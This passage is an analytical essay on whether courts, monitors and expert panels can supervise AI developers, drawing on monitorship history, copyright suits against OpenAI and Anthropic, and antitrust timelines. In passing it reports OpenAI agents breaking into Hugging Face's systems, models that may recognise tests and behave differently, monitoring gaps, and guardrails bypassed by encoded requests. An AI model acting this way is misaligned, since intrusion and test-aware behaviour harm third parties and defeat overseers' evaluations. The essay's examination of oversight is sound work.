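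The Second Circuit reversed Gleeson in July 2017. It held that he had no general power to supervise HSBC's agreement with the government, because the Constitution leaves prosecution to the executive branch (Justia's *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017)). Since he had no decision to make with the monitor's report, the report was not a "judicial document" that the public had a right to see. The agreement expired that December and the government dropped the charges. HSBC had acknowledged that the monitor found serious problems, but outsiders could not check how many the bank had fixed.

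There are good arguments for keeping monitors' reports secret. Root explains in *Greater Transparency in Monitor Reports* that employees may speak more frankly to a monitor if they don't expect to read their words in a newspaper. A report on a bank's weaknesses could also help money launderers, just as a report on OpenAI's safeguards could help hackers. But a monitor has less reason to be thorough if she knows that only the company and one government office will read her report.

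A judge could still supervise an AI developer under a consent decree despite the HSBC ruling, because she would need the monitor's reports to enforce her own order. The ruling would be a more serious problem for the California memorandum. Even if Bonta and OpenAI added a monitor to that agreement, the monitor would report to them, and a judge would probably see a report only if they ended up in court.

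### Twenty-three years in Oakland

A court began supervising the police in Oakland, California, in 2003, after a rookie officer reported that colleagues known as the "Riders" were beating people and planting evidence. The city agreed to 51 reforms in a settlement. Two civil rights lawyers who negotiated it expected the supervision to last five years at most, according to KTVU's *Oakland police in compliance with all 51 reforms*. It lasted 23 years and cost about $1 million a year.

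The department came close to finishing several times. In 2022 Judge William Orrick put it on a year's probation, the last step before release. He extended the probation after a report showed the department had mishandled two misconduct cases, and later admitted that he had "jumped the gun" (*Calif. Police Agency Nears End of Decades-Long Reform Oversight*). In May 2026 the monitor, Robert Warshaw, found for the first time that the department complied with all 51 reforms. By September it had again fallen short on one of them, which required it to complete at least 85% of serious misconduct investigations within 180 days. Some civil rights groups wanted Orrick to wait at least another year. He ended the supervision anyway, saying the court needed to "get out of the way" (AP's *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026)).

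LeRonne Armstrong, the police chief the city fired in 2023, had accused Warshaw of finding fault to keep his contract. Armstrong had an obvious reason to say so, and the department's repeated scandals are a simpler explanation for the delay. But the accusation is hard to disprove because the city paid Warshaw for as long as the department failed, and the court had no second team like the engineers who repeated audits in Gujarat.

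Oakland's federal oversight may have been worth the money. KTVU's *Oakland hiring constitutional policing head as federal oversight nears end* reports that the city paid $57 million over police misconduct from 2001 to 2011 and $35 million from 2011 to 2021. The $22 million drop is close to the full cost of the oversight, although payments could have fallen for other reasons.

### The Justice Department's limits on monitors

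Complaints about cost have influenced federal policy. Under Galeotti's May 2025 memorandum, prosecutors should require a monitor only if the benefits outweigh the expense and disruption. They must consider how likely the crime is to recur and harm important American interests, whether a regulator could do the job instead, and how good the company's own controls are. If they do require a monitor, they must cap the monitor's hourly rate and approve the budget, and prosecutors, the company and the monitor must meet at least twice a year. The Justice Department was also reviewing its existing monitorships to decide which were still necessary, according to Mondaq.

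A cap and a budget would have prevented some of the trouble at Apple. They do little to keep a monitor independent of the company, which still proposes the candidates. The policy also lets prosecutors treat a company's voluntary use of outside auditors as a reason not to appoint a monitor. An AI developer could cite evaluators it is free to dismiss to avoid having a monitor it has no power to remove. But the policy covers only criminal cases that one division of the Justice Department handles, so it does not bind Bonta or a judge in a civil suit.

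Veronica Root Martinez, a Duke law professor who has studied monitors for over a decade, is wary of general rules like these. In *Modern-Day Monitorships* (Root, 2016), she argued that different kinds of monitorship need different structures. In 2023 she proposed a way to make the outcomes of monitorships public (Duke Law, *Professor Veronica Root Martinez on improving transparency around corporate monitorships*, 2023). In *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (Martinez, 2026), she calls for clearer standards, selection by expertise, and measures of whether behavior has changed. Otherwise, she warns, monitorships may become "costly symbols of accountability".

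The argument for measuring behavior is persuasive. PwC checked whether Facebook had privacy controls, and Facebook passed, whereas the engineers in Gujarat measured chimney emissions.

### Who could monitor an AI developer?

Choosing monitors by expertise is difficult in AI because few people have it, and many of them learned it at the companies they would monitor. OpenAI's outside assessors include METR, whose founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. So did Paul Christiano, who started the research center where METR began and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Another assessor, Goodfire, has received investment from Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. These ties don't show that the assessors' work is biased, and METR has said it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations. But a lawyer could challenge nearly any qualified candidate over such ties.

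Funding can create conflicts of interest even for a research group that no one has hired as an inspector. OpenAI paid Epoch AI, a nonprofit, to develop FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, and had access to most of them. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced an impressive score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was paying. Epoch later said it should have been more open.

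An evaluator who takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. If the company decides who may test its next model, a group that publishes embarrassing results risks losing access. A court order could remove this pressure by guaranteeing the monitor access for the full term.

The ordinary rules on conflicts of interest would exclude many of the best candidates. The Second Circuit noted in Apple's case that a monitor appointed under the federal rule on special masters must meet the same standards of impartiality as a judge. Owning even one share of the company would disqualify her unless the parties and the judge agreed otherwise, and many former OpenAI employees hold its stock. Under the Justice Department's two-year rule, an engineer would need to have left OpenAI at least two years earlier, so she would never have worked on its current models. She also could not return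 for two years after the job ended, and AI companies pay their researchers far more than most monitors' staff earn.

A judge could relax these rules but require candidates to disclose their ties, sell their shares and stay out of decisions about former colleagues. She could also borrow from Gujarat by having the developer pay into a court-controlled fund, so that the developer couldn't withhold fees from a monitor it disliked. Random assignment would be harder because only a handful of groups can thoroughly test the most advanced AI models, whereas 42 auditing firms were working in the experiment's two regions in its first year. The outside auditors that developers have promised under a White House accord will also need some of the same people.

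Repeating a monitor's tests should be easier for AI models than for factories in Gujarat. A factory's smoke changes from day to day, but a developer can store an exact copy of a model, and a second team can run the same tests on it months later. This would expose a monitor who had misreported her results, but not one who had never thought to run the test that mattered. PwC's experience at Facebook suggests that the second failure is at least as likely.

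## Can judges get the technical knowledge they need?

If a monitor reports that OpenAI skipped an important safety test and OpenAI answers that the test is worthless, a judge has to decide which to believe. The judge probably has no training in computer science, but that alone isn't a serious objection, since judges without medical training regularly decide malpractice cases. A more serious objection is that some problems may be unsuitable for courts however much the judge knows.

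### Fuller's spider web

The classic version of that argument is Lon Fuller's *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), which circulated among law professors for about two decades before it was published. Fuller thought that a court differs from other decision-makers because it guarantees each side a chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments. He thought that chance was worth little in disputes he called "polycentric", or many-centered. He compared them to a spider web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension on all the others. One of his examples was a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums "in equal shares". A museum that gets the Renoir may care less about the Cézanne and more about the Bellows, so the lawyers can't argue about one painting at a time.

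An AI developer has the same problem when it divides its computing power. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people, and it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. Suppose a judge had to decide the right share. Chips that run safety experiments can't train the next model or answer customers' questions, so a larger share for safety would delay products and reduce the revenue available for next year's chips, including those for safety research. It might also delay safety research if the researchers need to study the next model. Doubling the share could more than double these effects, because at some point OpenAI might lose a major customer or fall behind a rival that takes less care. Each possible percentage would affect different people, most of whom would not be in court.

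Fuller thought such problems could be solved well only by letting a manager decide or letting the parties bargain. But he conceded that nearly every case has some polycentric elements and that the difference is one of degree. Whether OpenAI gave its safety committee the test results on time is hardly polycentric.

### Chayes, Horowitz and a school board's shortcut

In *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976), Abram Chayes argued that this picture of a court was out of date, because federal trial judges were already managing desegregation, prison and antitrust cases with many parties and no clear end. He also thought courts might be better at gathering information than people assumed. The opposing sides have strong incentives to find facts and challenge each other's evidence, the case limits what they need to find out, and the judge can hire her own experts. What she learns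 doesn't first pass through layers of officials with their own preconceptions.

*Musk v. Altman* supports Chayes on this point, since no regulator had found Brockman's private notes. But Chayes admitted that his list of advantages was one-sided, and he doubted whether a "relatively unspecialized trial judge" could make the predictions these cases call for.

In *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977), Donald Horowitz, a lawyer and political scientist, traced what happened in four cases where, he argued, judges misunderstood the problem and didn't get the result they wanted. One was *Hobson v. Hansen*, about racial discrimination in the public schools of Washington, D.C. The court eventually ordered the schools to equalize spending on teachers' salaries per pupil. It assumed that this spending improved pupils' performance, which social science had not established. *Review of "The Courts and Social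 Policy," by Donald L. Horowitz* (Howard, 1978) reports that school officials complied by moving teachers of special subjects between schools. OpenAI could similarly answer an order to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety by relabeling work it was already doing.

Horowitz (1983) stressed in *Decreeing Organizational Change* that organizations run on informal relationships that courts don't take into account. A judge can read OpenAI's release policy but may not learn whose objection actually stops a release.

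Howard thought Horowitz had chosen his examples of judicial failure selectively and had not shown that anyone else would do better. Legislatures, agencies and companies also misjudge problems and get results they didn't intend. Howard's reply is good in OpenAI's case, because its staff saw the agents' message board in May 2026 and didn't understand its significance. A judge's ignorance would matter less if the managers were nearly as ignorant, though managers can change their minds without holding a hearing.

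The history of structural injunctions also suggests that technical knowledge solves only part of the problem. In *The Dual Role of the Structural Injunction* (1990), Easton found that detailed instructions were fairly good at producing specific reforms but poor at creating agreement about what an institution was for. Experts can help a judge write better instructions, but they can't tell her which of OpenAI's purposes should come first.

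### Four ways to borrow an expert

Most of the technical knowledge in a lawsuit comes from experts the two sides hire. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge must first check that an expert used reliable methods. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested asking, among other things, whether anyone can test the method, how often it gives wrong answers and whether other scientists accept it. Cross-examination exposes many weak arguments. But each side looks for an expert who agrees with it, and the judge may hear two qualified people contradict each other, as in Judge Tjoflat's imaginary hearing about LabMD. In an AI case the two sides would also be unequal, because the developer employs the people who built the model, while the attorney general's expert might see only what the company hands over.

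Rule 706 lets a judge appoint an expert. Both sides can question the expert and, in most civil cases, must pay the expert's fees. This worked well in the litigation over silicone breast implants. Thousands of women said the implants had caused diseases of the immune system, and the two sides' experts disagreed. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer appointed a panel of four scientists, who spent about two years reviewing the research and found no good evidence that the implants caused these diseases. But judges seldom appoint experts. Only about a fifth of the trial judges surveyed for a 1993 study by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, had ever done so under the rule. Many judges prefer to leave the evidence to the parties, and they worry that a jury will believe whichever expert the court chose. In an AI case, a judge would also have trouble finding an expert independent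 of the developers.

Unlike an expert witness, a special master can hold hearings and make factual findings under Rule 53. The judge reviews those findings afresh unless the parties agree otherwise. But a judge can't hand over the central question of a case just because it is technical. In 1997 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson appointed Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who knew a lot about software, as special master to help decide whether Microsoft had violated an earlier consent decree by bundling its web browser with Windows. Microsoft objected, and in 1998 an appeals court ended the appointment because interpreting the decree was the judge's own job. An expert master could therefore settle disputes over access to OpenAI's models, but probably couldn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The technical committees in the Microsoft and Google antitrust cases avoided this problem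 because they only advised the enforcers.

A judge can also ask for a tutorial, in which the parties' experts explain the science before she rules. Tutorials are common in patent cases. In March 2018 Judge William Alsup held one on climate change in a suit by San Francisco and Oakland against oil companies, and he prepared questions for both sides. A judge can learn the vocabulary from a tutorial and see where the two sides agree. But she can't rely on it to settle a disputed fact, because the experts work for the parties and usually aren't under oath. Alsup accepted the science of global warming but dismissed the case that June because he thought the problem belonged to Congress and the president, a judgment about the role of courts that the tutorial couldn't make for him. An appeals court later set that ruling aside on jurisdictional grounds.

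### Judge Mehta's crystal ball

Judge Mehta had a great deal of expert help in the Google search case. He still wrote in his September 2025 decision, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), that the court had "no expertise" in "the engineering of GenAI technologies". He added that courts usually resolve disputes about the past, but this one had to "gaze into a crystal ball", which he didn't consider one of a judge's strengths.

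The judge had good reason to be cautious. No witness at the 2023 trial on Google's liability testified that AI products were a near-term threat to search engines. At the 2025 hearing on remedies, the first witness discussed that threat. Hiring better experts in 2023 would not have helped the judge, because people who worked in the industry had not predicted the threat either, or at least had not said so in court.

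Kate Brennan, associate director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, rejected the excuse. She said nobody needed a crystal ball to see that Google would use its search monopoly to succeed in AI. She may be right about Google's advantages, but her claim is also a prediction. A judge who ordered the sale of a business because of it would need evidence that it was likely to come true.

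Mehta relied on rules about proof to deal with what he didn't know. In December, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued its final judgment, he explained that he had rejected remedies for which the plaintiffs had too little evidence. For example, they had not shown how making Google share its advertising data would increase competition. Where doubts remained after he weighed the evidence, he decided in the plaintiffs' favor, because antitrust law resolves doubts about a remedy against a company that has broken the law. Such a rule lets a judge decide without knowing the answer, but the decision may still be wrong.

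### Millions of ChatGPT conversations

Courts have already decided technical disputes about AI companies' internal operations. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that ChatGPT was trained on its articles and sometimes reproduced them. The *Times* and other news publishers wanted the logs of ChatGPT's responses to show how often it did so. OpenAI was deleting some of these logs, often at users' request.

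At a conference in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything. Instead she asked whether it could separate out the deleted chats or anonymize them, and what the legal obstacle was: "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not?" She still had no clear answer on May 13, when she ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

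OpenAI (2025) protested the next day that the order would force it to disregard its commitments to "hundreds of millions of people", among others. But it also told Wang that it was taking steps to comply, despite the engineering difficulties. When Wang refused to reconsider, she noted that this answered her question by showing that OpenAI could keep the chats.

The remaining dispute was about statistics. OpenAI had kept tens of billions of conversations and argued that the deleted ones would add nothing. That is true only if the deleted chats resemble the retained ones. Wang had imagined a user who gets around the newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. If such users delete more chats than others do, any sample of the retained chats will understate the copying. She asked both sides to propose a way to check whether the deleted chats differed from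 the retained ones.

In June Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, upheld Wang's order. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they may have been infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He relied on common sense rather than data, which was enough to justify keeping evidence but would have been weak support for finding OpenAI liable. That fall, Wang lifted the duty to preserve new chats.

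The two sides then argued over a sample of 20 million chats. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered it to produce them all, and in January 2026 Stein affirmed her decision, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. National Law Review (2026) calls the chats OpenAI wanted to produce "cherry-picked". Whatever OpenAI's motive, a search would miss any copying that nobody thought to search for. Calculating how common copying is also requires counting the chats that contain none. To protect users, OpenAI had to remove identifying details from the chats, and a court order limited who could see them.

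In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). An expert can compare logs from before and after the filter to estimate its effect.

Wang had to decide whether a company could store certain files and whether a sample was fair, and she could do both without understanding how ChatGPT produces a sentence. OpenAI's engineers knew the answer to the first question, and statisticians have studied the second for a century. The *Times* also had the money and the motive to challenge everything OpenAI told her. Still, the case slightly resembled Fuller's spider web, because her order affected the privacy of people around the world who were not parties, and she turned down a ChatGPT user who asked to intervene.

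### Song lyrics and Claude

Courts have come closest to supervising a model's behavior in a lawsuit over song lyrics. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 because its Claude models could reproduce the words of their songs. In August 2024 they asked for a preliminary injunction that would require Anthropic to maintain the "guardrails" it had already installed to keep Claude from giving out lyrics, and to stop using the publishers' lyrics to train new models.

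Judge Eumi Lee strongly recommended at a hearing that the parties settle the first part, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation* (2024). They did so on December 30. In the *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order* (2025), Anthropic promised to maintain the guardrails in its current models and products. It must also apply them to future models, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools* (2024) reported. Anthropic may change how the guardrails work as long as it doesn't make them materially less effective. If the publishers find lyrics getting through, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and reply in writing.

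Lee didn't have to decide how good a guardrail should be, because the agreement uses what Anthropic had already built as the standard. She also didn't have to know how the guardrail works, because a publisher can ask Claude for a song and compare the answer with the sheet music. The agreement could still produce a hard dispute, for example if a new model refuses simple requests but gives out lyrics when a user asks in code. An expert could then run the same requests on the old and new models and count the failures.

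The request about training had no such standard. Lee denied it in March 2025, finding that the publishers had not shown the irreparable harm that an injunction requires. She also dismissed some of their claims, with permission to try again. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the publishers had failed to show that other users had obtained copies of the lyrics. Lee could not have learned whether they had through her own study, but Anthropic's logs might have contained that information.

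Safety guardrails are harder to judge than guardrails for song lyrics. Everyone can recognize a verse of a famous song, but experts may disagree about whether an answer on virology would help a terrorist or just repeat a textbook. Also, nobody can list every dangerous request, while the list of songs is finite.

### What the experts don't know either

A judge who lacks technical knowledge can get it from experts, but only if they have it. The scientists on the breast implant panel could answer Judge Pointer's question because other researchers had already studied thousands of women. A panel on the safety of a new AI model might have to report that nobody knows whether the model is safe.

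The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). In an October 2026 review, METR found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. A court can use this kind of evidence because it identifies particular weaknesses that OpenAI can confirm or dispute. But a review that found no gaps would not prove that there were none.

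The same is true of most tests of AI models. A model that breaks into a test computer can break into that kind of computer, but one that fails may have had poor instructions or too little time, or may have recognized the test and behaved differently. An expert who wants to testify that a model is safe would have trouble answering the *Daubert* questions. Others can repeat her tests, but she can't say how often models that pass them turn out to be dangerous, because the worst outcomes have not happened and she has no cases to count. A judge could admit the results as evidence of what the model did in the tests, but not let the expert testify that the model is safe.

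When nobody knows the answer, the side with the burden of proof loses. In a contempt hearing, that side would be the attorney general, who needs clear and convincing evidence. The field's ignorance would therefore protect the developer, unless the order required the developer to prove it had met some definite condition.

Some questions about a developer's mandate are already within an expert's reach:

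| Question | Could an expert settle it now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI run a required test before releasing a model? | Yes | The company has records, and an engineer can check them |
| Do the model weights that it published work? | Yes | Anyone with enough computing power can run them |
| Are a new model's guardrails weaker than the old one's on a fixed set of requests? | Yes | The expert can give both models the same requests |
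| What share of computing power went to safety research? | Yes, if the order defines safety research | Usage records show which projects used the chips |
| Can a model carry out a certain kind of cyberattack? | Only if it succeeds | A failure may reflect a poor test |
| Will a model behave as safely in use as it did in testing? | No | Tests can't cover every situation, and models may recognize them |
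| Is a rival likely to build AGI within two years? | No | Experts can give forecasts, but they disagree widely and have no past cases to learn from |
| Will releasing a model benefit humanity? | No | The effects are uncertain, and people disagree about how to weigh them |

Research may change some of these answers from "no" to "yes". Better tests could tell a judge much more about how a model will behave, and a few years of accurate forecasts would make experts on AGI more credible. But research can't fully answer the last question, because part of it isn't technical. Suppose an expert could prove that a model would cure a disease, put a million people out of work and make one government much more powerful. The judge would still have to decide whether these effects, taken together, were a benefit to humanity.

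## Can a court act fast enough?

When the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* in 2001, six years had passed since Microsoft began the disputed conduct. The court remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". The case had moved quickly through the courts, since many cases of that size take more than three years to get from complaint to appeal. But the court wrote that by the time a court rules, the companies and products have probably changed, so an order against the original conduct may achieve little.

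### How long the cases took

The table counts months from the complaint:

| Case | Complaint | Decision on liability | Final remedy | End of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | May 1998 | 23 months | 54 months | 73 months |
| Google search | October 2020 | 46 months | 62 months | Pending |
| *Musk v. Altman* | August 2024 | 21 months, when the judge dismissed the claims as too late | None | Musk said he would appeal |

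Microsoft's 54 months include a breakup order that the first judge issued after 25 months and the appeals court threw out. The appeals over the second remedy ended with the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts, ex rel. v. Microsoft Corporation* (2004). Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to pause some of the remedies in the meantime, according to the company's *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026). *Musk v. Altman* was the fastest of the three at 21 months, but it ended "essentially on a technicality" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so there was no ruling on whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

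AI developers released many models in that time. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 by definition. The next table shows which public model had the highest score at six moments in the Google and Musk cases:

| Moment in court | Best public model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024: Musk sues OpenAI, and Judge Mehta finds Google liable | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 130 |
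| March 2025: Judge Gonzalez Rogers refuses to block OpenAI's conversion | o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 143 |
| September 2025: Mehta decides on remedies for Google | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150 |
| December 2025: Mehta enters the final judgment | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 153 |
| January 2026: Gonzalez Rogers refuses to end Musk's case without a trial | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 155 |
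| May 2026: the jury rejects Musk's claims | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 162 |

Twelve models broke the record while Musk's suit was pending. The last of them came out four days before the trial opened.

### What 25 points means

Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise about 25 points during a 21-month case, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The actual increase during Musk's suit was larger, about 32 points. A month after he sued, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and they scored well above older models. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, the score would have risen only about 10 points over 21 months.

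When Musk sued in August 2024, a judge writing a safety order for the best available model would have thought mostly about what a chatbot tells its users. Two months after the verdict, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. An order about openness would have aged just as badly. Suppose it had required OpenAI to publish a model as good as the best one at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later OpenAI voluntarily published gpt-oss-120b, which scored 141, eleven points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

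The index is an imperfect measure of how far a court falls behind. It needs at least four test results for each model, according to Epoch AI, and its scores are uncertain. GPT-5.5 Pro's true score, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 159 to 165. The index also leaves out models that developers use only internally, which may be the most dangerous. Most importantly, it measures ability, and a model can gain 25 points without becoming any safer or more beneficial. The calculation shows how much the technology changes during a lawsuit, but whether an order becomes obsolete depends on what the order requires.

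### Finding out about a breach

The months in the first table don't include the time before anyone sues. A court can shorten that time by imposing reporting duties. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. But the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

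A court order could require earlier reporting by listing events that OpenAI must report whether or not its staff understand them, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be sealed. This would produce many false alarms. Early reports are also often wrong, and a company that expects the state to use its reports in a lawsuit will have its lawyers write them as vaguely as the order allows.

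Dated reports would also help with the problem that defeated Musk's lawsuit. If OpenAI had to announce each major change in its structure, a jury could more easily decide when a donor should have known about it. That would be fairer to both sides, though the period for suing would start sooner.

Reporting depends on records, and a company can avoid creating them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) accuses Google of systematically destroying employees' messages, even after it had a duty to keep them, and of training employees not to create "bad" evidence. Judge Mehta did not punish Google for failing to preserve evidence.

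### Deciding who is right

A federal judge's fastest order is a temporary restraining order. She can grant one before the other side responds if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. It lasts up to 14 days, and she can extend it once for the same period, or for longer if the other side agrees. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities rises by only about one point in four weeks, so an order this short is unlikely to become outdated before it expires.

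However, the judge may have heard only one side, and the party seeking the order may have its own motives. Musk, for instance, runs a competing AI company. If he could stop a release by describing an alarming test result that OpenAI had no time to explain, he would benefit even if the judge lifted the order two weeks later. A mistaken halt could also hurt the public, for example by delaying a model that repairs security flaws.

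To keep an order in place for longer, the judge must hold a hearing on a preliminary injunction, which takes more time. Seven months after Musk sued, Gonzalez Rogers refused his request for a preliminary injunction. She offered him a fast trial on the trust claim instead, but it opened almost 14 months later.

A trial can start much sooner. In the Microsoft case, it began five months after the complaint. Judge Jackson combined the preliminary injunction hearing with the full trial, as the federal rules allow. He limited each side to 12 witnesses plus two for rebuttal and took their main testimony in writing. Microsoft later objected that the early date had kept it from gathering evidence, but it couldn't name a document or witness it had failed to obtain, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the schedule.

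In an AI case, a schedule like that would probably hurt the attorney general more than the developer. OpenAI already has its own test results and emails, while the state would have to get them from the company. Brockman's private notes might never have become public in a case that reached trial in five months.

### Designing the remedy

Jackson also tried to save time on the remedy, but that went badly. On April 28, 2000, the government proposed splitting Microsoft in two, and on June 7 he ordered the split with almost no changes to the proposal. He refused to hear the 23 witnesses Microsoft had offered on the effects of a breakup because he thought only experience could show who was right.

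The appeals court held that a disputed prediction is still a factual dispute, and that Microsoft had a right to present evidence about it. The court replaced Jackson with another judge, and the final remedy came 29 months after his order. His shortcut was only one of the reasons, since the appeals court had also rejected some of his findings against Microsoft, and he had given secret interviews to reporters during the case. But the ruling is a warning to any judge who wants to regulate an AI developer quickly, because nearly everything she might order would rest on a prediction.

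Mehta used the slower process with Google. He allowed about six months for gathering evidence and then heard nearly 50 witnesses, some through earlier recorded or written testimony. He issued the final judgment 16 months after he found Google liable. The delay also improved the judgment, because a remedy issued in the fall of 2024 might not have covered chatbots.

A judge can save some of this time by hearing evidence on remedies during the main trial. The D.C. Circuit allows this as long as the trial covers relief. If the defendant wins, though, the work is wasted, as it was for the damages expert who was testifying while Musk's jury deliberated. The parties also have to argue about how to fix a violation before they know which violation, if any, the judge will find.

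### Updating an order

An earlier Microsoft case shows how technology can outpace a court order. Microsoft settled that antitrust case with a consent decree in 1994, before most people had used a web browser. Three years later, the Justice Department tried to use the decree to stop Microsoft from bundling its browser with Windows, but the appeals court held that the bundling didn't violate it. By then the government had filed the new case that took 54 months to reach a final remedy.

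In federal court, the more direct way to update an order is a motion under Rule 60(b)(5), which lets a judge change a judgment when "applying it prospectively is no longer equitable". Judges apply the *Rufo* test of changed circumstances to these motions. California's state courts, where Bonta is suing OpenAI, can also modify an injunction after a material change in the facts, or if the ends of justice require it.

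The procedure for changing court orders has made it easier for defendants to loosen them than for plaintiffs to tighten them. A company that agreed to a decree can reasonably object if the government later demands terms the company never accepted. Judges also have to protect the finality of their rulings, or each new AI model would give one side a reason to reargue the whole case. Even requests that a decree invites can pile up. For example, waivers for AT&T's former local companies began taking years.

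Mehta declined to ban Google's payments for default placement but said he might revisit the question. The U.S. Department of Justice argues in its appeal that acting later could be too late, because new AI products threaten Google's dominance now and "a competitive window may close". The judgment against Google is supposed to last six years, a period that seemed like an eternity in 2001. The government had asked for up to ten years and Google for three.

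### Does speed make supervision futile?

Court orders about a particular technique are probably pointless if they take five years to write and the technology changes every few months. If a judge had told OpenAI in 2024 exactly how to filter a chatbot's answers, the order would have been of little use for supervising agents.

Duties about who decides, what they must record and whom they must tell usually last longer. For example, a rule that a safety committee must receive test results thirty days before a release would have made as much sense for GPT-5.5 Pro as for o1.

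These duties can still become obsolete if they are triggered by the wrong event. A rule about releases would not have covered the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A duty to inform the committee before any test of a model's hacking ability would have covered them, but someone in 2024 would have had to foresee that such tests could themselves be dangerous.

A lawsuit can also change a company's behavior before the judge orders anything. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Google said during the remedies proceedings that it had already removed from its contracts the terms that Mehta had found exclusionary. But companies tend to make the concessions that hurt them least. Mehta found that no existing rival had taken market share from Google by then, and the government argued that banning those terms alone would preserve the status quo. OpenAI dropped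 its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business while Musk's suit was pending, but two attorneys general had also objected to the plan, so it's hard to know how much the suit contributed.

None of this helps with harm done before a judge hears about it, such as the attack on Hugging Face or the publication of a dangerous model's weights. A court can still impose penalties afterward, but they wouldn't undo the harm. The D.C. Circuit thought the threat of damages would deter some companies even where an order came too late to be useful, though deterrence works less well against accidents that a company doesn't expect.

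OpenAI's staff had a warning on June 27, ten days before the company resumed the tests. That left enough time for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within a day, but nobody outside the company knew that one was needed. Even if Bonta had received the staff's assessment that day, he would have read that there was no need to stop the tests.

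## Is it easier for a court to halt an AI developer than to steer one?

If a judge had learned of OpenAI's hacking tests in late June 2026, she could have ordered the company to stop them without deciding how to run them safely. Lawyers call an order that only forbids something a prohibitory injunction, and one that requires the defendant to act a mandatory injunction.

Judges prefer forbidding conduct to requiring it. A defendant can nearly always obey an order to do nothing, one forbidden act is enough to prove a violation, and the managers keep control of everything else. Before trial, a ban usually preserves the status quo until the judge has heard the evidence, and the Ninth Circuit calls mandatory orders, which require a party to act, "particularly disfavored" at that stage. With an AI developer, though, it isn't obvious what the status quo is. A judge could limit the developer to its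 current models, or she could let it continue its existing business of building new ones.

Many bans also come with a condition. Unlike a flat ban on training new models, an order not to train them "without adequate safeguards" requires the judge to decide what is adequate each time the company says it is ready.

A conditional halt can work if the condition is definite. In 1984 Judge John Sirica stopped University of California scientists from testing genetically engineered bacteria on potato plants outdoors, because the federal agency that approved the test had not properly assessed its environmental effects. He had to decide only whether the agency had done the assessment the law required, not whether the bacteria were safe. An appeals court upheld the halt but lifted his broader ban on approving similar experiments. The scientists ran the test in 1987.

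### Florida's motion

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a state court in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges deceptive marketing, negligence, defective design and public nuisance, mostly because of ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults. It seeks damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and permanent orders about children's data and misleading safety claims. It does not expressly seek an order stopping OpenAI from developing models. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September for lack of jurisdiction over the state consumer claims.

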